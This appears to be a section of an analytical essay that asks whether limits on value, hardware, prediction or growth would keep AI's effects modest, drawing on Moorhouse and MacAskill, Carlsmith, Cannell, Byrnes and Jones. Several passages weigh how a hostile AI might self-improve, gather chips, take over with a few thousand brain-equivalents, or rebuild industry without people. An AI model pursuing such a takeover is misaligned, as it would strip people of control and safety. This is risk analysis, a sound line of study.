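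If value has an upper limit but no lower limit, the best possible future is worth about as much as one or two utopias, while misery around every reachable star could be 10²² times as bad as a utopia is good. Any chance of that misery above roughly one in 10²² would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who favors an upper limit because it fits common sense would have to accept that extinction might be better than survival.

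Adding a floor avoids this conclusion but leads to others. If a world full of suffering is already close to the floor, making that world vastly larger hardly makes it worse. If goods and bads have separate limits, it would then be worth adding any amount of further suffering to such a world in return for a little happiness.

Whether to count good and bad things separately matters even in a wonderful future. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a civilisation that fills all 10²² star systems but uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things. The same fraction of the world's wealth today would be about four millionths of a cent. If we apply tanh to the good and the bad separately, the good scores 1 and the bad subtracts 0.76, which leaves 0.24. If a tenth as much went to bad things, the future would score 0.90, and if half as much did, it would score 0.54.

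Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the curve avoids this, but then a tiny change to the universe can greatly change its score. A universe with a million galaxies of misery and just enough happiness to balance them scores 0. Adding one utopia around one star raises the score to 0.76.

These cases explain why *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that a ceiling on value would not divide futures into the nearly worthless and the nearly best. A civilisation can survive and prosper but fall anywhere between the two because of the suffering it contains. If value has no lower limit, it can even be far worse than nothing. Different groups might control different parts of space, some creating happiness and others misery, and the value of the future would depend on how much each controlled. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only one kind of bounded view on which a very good future is easy to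 reach. It has a low ceiling, applies only to the difference humanity makes, and subtracts bad from good before applying the ceiling. They consider it implausible for the reasons above.

Their argument is stronger against using an upper limit on value to justify caring only about catastrophe than against the limit itself, because unbounded views have fanatical implications that many people find just as hard to accept.

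### Acting without knowing whether there is a ceiling

Someone who is unsure whether value has a ceiling might average an outcome's scores across different views. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a person divides their confidence equally among three views, two with a ceiling and one without. If the best feasible future counts as 1 on each view and extinction as 0, a common-sense utopia might score 0.8 on the two bounded views and 0.0001 on the unbounded one. The average is about 0.53, so a guaranteed common-sense utopia would be better than an even chance of the best future or extinction, which scores 0.5.

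But the decision to make the best future worth 1 on every view is arbitrary. During the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we can affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, the same small improvement was therefore a much smaller share of the best future. By this method, someone who learned of the discovery should have given that view less than a billionth of its previous weight in everyday choices, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find absurd.

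Alternatively, one could assume that something small, such as stubbing a toe, is equally bad on all the views. The best future would then be worth up to 10²² utopias on the unbounded view but only one or two on the bounded ones. Even for someone who gave the unbounded view a 1% chance of being right, it would determine almost every choice involving the distant future. This would be fanaticism again, but based on a small chance that a moral theory is true rather than a small chance of winning a prize. Philosophers disagree about how to compare value across theories, and about whether such comparisons make sense.

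## Whether a limit makes the outcome modest

People who expect AI to have modest effects usually argue from limits on hardware, prediction, intelligence or economic output, and they need no view on whether value has a ceiling. We can test each of their arguments by comparing two levels of ability:

- *C* is the ceiling, the most that AI could ever do.
- *T* is the threshold, the level at which some particular effect occurs.

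The ceiling prevents the effect only if *C* is below *T*. If a river can never rise more than six metres, a town behind a seven-metre wall is safe from it, but a town behind a four-metre wall can still flood.

Each effect has its own threshold. The effects people argue about most are mass automation of jobs, a decisive military advantage for whoever has the best systems, and human loss of control over AI. Writers who argue from limits often try to estimate *C* but rarely say where *T* is. *T* is hard to judge, partly because it depends on what everyone else can do. For example, an air force that would have won any war in 1940 would lose quickly today.

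### What each ceiling would prevent

The human brain does every mental job that people are paid for on about 20 watts, so physical limits on hardware can't put *C* below the ability of a person. Machines might always be much less efficient than brains, but Steven Byrnes points out that this would hardly matter for the cost of mental work. A computer that matched a person while using a thousand times as much power would need 20 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in most rich countries. The chips would cost more than the electricity, but their price is a practical limit.

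Limits on prediction apply to both sides of a conflict. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that no amount of computation lets anyone predict an enemy, but the enemy can't predict the AI either. Neither of two poker players can foresee the next card, but the better one still usually wins over a long evening. Chaos puts *C* below *T* only for plans that need an exact long-range forecast, such as starting a rumour today that is certain to decide an election in four years.

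Limiting AI to the intelligence of the most capable people would not prevent mass automation, because an AI only has to do a job about as well as the people who do it now, for less money. When researchers slowed AI down to a human pace, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters, but that would be good enough for a company that wanted to replace its canvassers. The same limit would make it much harder for one AI system to outwit a whole country, so it might matter more for loss of control than for automation.

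An economic bottleneck can prevent one effect of AI and leave another untouched. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if AI did all the mental work people could do remotely, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. That rules out explosive growth in their example, but machines would still have taken over tasks that make up a third of the economy, which is mass automation by any ordinary standard.

### How many brains a data centre could run

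We can check how tight the hardware limit is by estimating how many human brains' worth of computation the largest data centres could do. For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of estimating this power. He gave most weight to a count of the signals that pass between neurons. About 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second, and he allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match what a brain can do, given the right software.

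The rest of the calculation takes three steps:

1. A computer that does 10¹³ FLOP per joule needs 100 watts to do 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
2. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. In November 2026 it was second to a site in New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037.
3. Dividing 950 megawatts by 100 watts gives 9.5 million brain-equivalents.

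The power estimate is the most reliable of the three inputs. Epoch AI says such figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The other two inputs could be wrong by much more. The table uses 950 megawatts throughout, and its last column uses the efficiency Rahman gives for NVIDIA's H100 chip with 16-bit numbers.

| FLOP/s needed per brain | Brains at 10¹³ FLOP per joule | Brains at 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule |
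|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 950 million | 130 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 9.5 million | 1.3 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 95,000 | 13,000 |
| 10²¹ | about 10 | about 1 |

The last column is closer to what Colossus 2 can do with sixteen-bit numbers. Today's chips reach 10¹³ only with shorter numbers. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2's chips would be equivalent to 1.1 million H100s from July 2026. One H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so if a brain needs that much, the chips could match 1.1 million brains. The last row is an extreme case, since Carlsmith puts the chance that a brain's abilities require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

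Systems with equal computation can differ in ability. Carlsmith compares his estimate to counting the bricks in the only bridge you have ever seen. You can use the count to estimate how many bricks would be enough for another bridge, but you can't learn from it how to build one or whether a better design would need fewer. A pocket calculator uses a tiny fraction of a brain's computation and does arithmetic faster than any person, and a large data centre running bad software may do nothing useful.

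Memory matters as well as speed. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell estimates that a brain stores about 10 terabytes and that a high-end chip in 2023 held about 100 gigabytes. A brain-sized model would therefore have needed about a hundred such chips, though the same chips could run many copies of it at once. He also points out that a population of AIs would consist of many copies of a few minds. Copies of the same mind share its blind spots, so a million copies would be less useful for some purposes than a million different people.

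Even so, the table is enough to reject the claim that computers are too weak for AI to matter. If developers had the software, one site could run at least thousands of brain-equivalents, and probably more than a million, unless brains need far more computation than Carlsmith expects.

### Why a sudden leap is unlikely

Limits are a better argument against a sudden leap, in which an AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a civilisation within days. Cannell considers this the most obviously dangerous scenario, because people would have only one chance to make the AI safe. To make the leap, an AI would need far better chips, far more of them, or far better software.

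He argues that it couldn't get any of these quickly enough. New chips take months or years to design and produce. If the brain is already close to the practical limit of efficiency, as he claims, even an AI that invented a new way to make computers could not quickly gain a factor of a million. Stealing or renting chips would not be enough either. In 2023 he estimated that the world had under a million high-end AI chips and guessed that about a tenth of them were available to rent.

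Cannell compares AI software to video games. Programmers get nearly everything they can out of each new console within a few years, and nobody will ever make a modern game engine run on a 1970s Atari. He thinks evolution and human researchers have independently found much the same way of learning, so a vastly better one is unlikely to appear suddenly.

He then calculates how fast an AI could improve if each redesign required training a new model from the beginning:

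1. Training an AI at the human level takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and each level above that takes ten times as much as the last.
2. A million chips, each doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, do a little under 10²⁶ FLOP a day.
3. If the human level takes 10²⁶ FLOP, reaching the next level takes about twelve days.
4. If it takes only 10²⁴, the first two levels above human take a little over a day between them, and the third takes about twelve days. (Cannell says an AI could perhaps gain three levels in a week, slightly more than his figures allow.)

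These numbers are out of date. Colossus 2 alone now has about as much computing power as Cannell assumed for the whole world, so an AI would no longer need to seize chips on several continents. But the models have grown too. If GPT-6 took about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, as the growth trend implies, Colossus 2 would need two months to train a similar model, even with every chip running at peak speed. A model ten times larger would take more than a year and a half.

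The calculation covers only complete retraining. One commenter replied that AI researchers would mostly adjust and combine existing models, which is much faster, and would rarely need a large training run. Cannell partly agreed but thought large runs would remain the main way models gain lasting knowledge. Another commenter expected AI to improve about a hundredfold in six to twelve months, give or take a factor of ten, before it needed new hardware. I think this supports Cannell's narrower claim, but a hundredfold improvement within a year would still be alarming.

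Physical processes also cause delays. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that even if an AI ran thousands of experiments at once, each would still take as long as the action or measurement involved. The essay mentions drug development, where progress has become so much harder that people call the trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards).

Construction is also slow. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single data centre doubles every ten months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes almost three years. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028, a little over twice the present record.

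### Rivals, and time to adapt

Slower progress gives other people time to respond. Cannell argues that each year without a leap makes people and their AI systems more capable together, which raises *T*, the level an AI would need to overpower them, while *C* stays the same.

A limit on the speed of growth matters most for its effect on military advantage. Suppose the leading developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year and a rival on the same path is three months behind. The rival then has about 56% as much as the leader. If growth speeds up to tenfold a month and the rival stays three months behind, it has only 0.1% as much. A limit that kept growth near tenfold a year would make it much harder for one developer to dominate the rest, even if it had no effect on how capable AI eventually became.

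But extra time helps only if people use it well. Governments could spend several extra years writing rules and testing systems, or encouraging companies to build faster. Rival AI systems might also restrain one another without protecting anyone else, just as two evenly matched armies can destroy the country they are fighting over.

### Danger well below the ceiling

Byrnes thinks Cannell's argument about efficiency has little bearing on whether AI could take over. Cannell estimated that chips made in 2021 were equivalent to about five million brains, which Byrnes said seemed like plenty. When he realised that limited memory might reduce the number to about 5,000, he pointed out that Hitler and Stalin had one brain each, and said 5,000 was probably enough too.

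The examples are weaker than they look. Hitler and Stalin each controlled a state with millions of people who obeyed orders, and would have achieved very little without them. The conquistadors, whom Byrnes also mentions, had local allies and brought diseases that killed much of the population. The examples do support the claim that somebody no cleverer than other capable people can gain enormous power under the right conditions, so an AI might not need to be anywhere near a physical limit to do the same. It would still need a way to get people or machines to act for it.

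Another reply, in the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, is that an AI could use a brain the size of a factory. All the human brains in the world run on about 1.6 × 10¹¹ watts, which is less than 1% of the energy people use, so a limit on thinking per watt still allows a great deal of thinking in total. Cannell largely accepts that energy doesn't hold back AI in data centres, though he expects it to matter for robots, which have to carry their power supply. He adds that 5 terawatts, more than the world's entire electricity supply, would run only 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each, but that is still more than the number of people employed in the United States.

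Cannell also gives an economic reason for thinking AI would not kill everyone. He expects people to remain useful as efficient, general-purpose robots long after AI has taken most of the better-paid mental work, so even a hostile AI would have reasons to keep them alive. Byrnes says he sometimes hears a similar argument, that chip factories need so many workers and suppliers that an AI could not replace its own hardware without people.

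He answers that an AI might need only a few dexterous robots and a solar panel at first, and could then rebuild industry over decades. That is speculative, and nobody has shown that a few robots could do it. But even if AI needs people, that need protects them only from an AI that plans for its own survival, and only until machines can do the work. It does not protect them from a person who uses AI to cause a disaster.

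Cannell himself does not conclude that the outcome will be modest. He calls the arrival of human-level AI the closing chapter of human history and thinks that if AI causes our extinction, it will probably do so by gradually outcompeting us. He imagines people dying because they can no longer afford the technology that would keep them alive. This could happen without any sudden leap, and AI would only have to be more efficient than the brain at earning money.

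### Limits on speed and limits on the final level

Cannell argues for a limit on the speed of growth, while the test with *C* and *T* concerns the final level. If *C* is above *T*, slower growth delays the effect but doesn't prevent it. Suppose an effect requires a hundred times as much effective compute as we have today. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10 each year, we reach that level in two years. With a factor of 2.5 it takes five years, and with a factor of 1.4 it takes almost fourteen.

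A ceiling also slows growth before anyone reaches it. We can calculate how much with Ord's equation for growth that levels off. For the table, we assume that growth starts at about tenfold a year and the threshold is a hundred times today's level.

| Height of the ceiling | Years until the threshold |
|---|---|
| No ceiling | 2.0 |
| 10 times the threshold | 2.05 |
| Twice the threshold | 2.3 |
| 10% above the threshold | 3.0 |
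| 1% above the threshold | 4.0 |
| Below the threshold | never |

A ceiling ten times higher than the threshold delays the effect by about two weeks. Even a ceiling only 1% above the threshold at most doubles the wait. Levelling off therefore makes little difference unless the ceiling is below the threshold or almost exactly at it.

Real progress may not follow this curve. Developers may run into several practical limits in turn, each of which could delay them for years. Long delays can change the outcome, because people may use the time to agree on rules or learn how to control the systems they are building. But an argument for slow progress is an argument for a modest outcome only if it explains what will have changed by the time AI reaches the threshold.

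### A cap on gains does not cap losses

If a limit kept the benefits of AI small, that would be a reason to take fewer risks for them. Suppose someone can keep what they have, worth *s*, or gamble on a prize worth *M* with a probability *p* of losing everything. The gamble has the higher expected value only if (1 − *p*)*M* is greater than *s*, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − *s*/*M*. This is 99% if the prize is worth a hundred times what they have now, but only about 9% if it is worth 10% more.

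Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applies this idea to economic growth and human extinction. He measures how good a year of life is with a standard formula from economics:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here *c* is a person's yearly consumption, measured so that today's American average is 1, and being dead has a utility of zero. The number γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, economists replace the second term with the logarithm of *c*, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, and utility has no upper limit. If γ is above 1, utility cannot exceed *ū*.

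Jones sets *ū* using the value that Americans place on their lives. They treat a year of life as worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average consumption, so today's utility is 6. For γ = 2, the risk worth taking for unlimited wealth follows in four steps:

1. The formula becomes *u* = *ū* − 1/*c*. Since *u* is 6 when *c* is 1, *ū* must be 7.
2. As consumption grows without limit, 1/*c* shrinks to zero and utility approaches 7. Infinite wealth would make a year of life only one sixth better than it is now.
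3. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, an AI that made everyone infinitely rich would be worth a risk of extinction of at most 1 − 6/7, or about 14%.
4. Without AI, consumption would still grow by 2% a year. With the rate at which Jones discounts the future, that growth is worth half as much as becoming infinitely rich at once, so the acceptable risk falls to 7%.

The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking for each benefit under his model. In the last column, AI also halves the yearly death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

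| γ | Ceiling on utility (today is 6) | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 106 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The first row also has a ceiling, but it is almost eighteen times today's level, and a 93% chance of extinction is acceptable in the model to approach it. The results in the other two rows are cautious because their ceilings are low. With γ at exactly 1, there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that many economists prefer values of γ above 1.

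Jones also considers a simpler case in which society can use AI for as long as it likes. AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. With logarithmic utility, the best choice is to use it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk is 4%. With γ = 3, it should stop after about two and a half years, when the total risk is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to illustrate how sensitive the answer is.

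Longer lives change the result because extra years can be as good as earlier ones, while the benefit of more wealth in any given year levels off. For γ = 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, even if growth reaches only 10% a year. So a cap on what people gain from wealth is a reason for caution only if AI's main benefit is wealth.

Giving more weight to the distant future makes the difference much larger. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, because extinction then destroys more of what counts. If the death rate halves, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, partly because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. If the number of births each year is fixed instead and lives become twice as long, a society that doesn't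 discount the future should accept a risk of up to 50%. These results depend on adding up everyone's years of life, so someone who thinks the value of a whole population levels off need not accept them.

An unimpressed participant in a forum discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, summed up the paper's argument as saying that people who don't care much about wonderful or terrible futures won't give up much to reach or avoid them. This summary is fair for wonderful futures, since Jones assumes that extra consumption soon stops mattering, but it is wrong for terrible ones, because in his formula utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

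The missing floor also makes the model give absurd results at low levels of consumption. With γ = 2, utility reaches zero when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that anyone who lives on less would be better off dead. The model may be a reasonable guide for people who are already rich and might become richer, but not for the very poor.

Jones acknowledges other gaps in the model. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk. The model also leaves out research that could make AI safer. If waiting a few years would lower the risk, society might do better to delay AI than to use it now or give it up.
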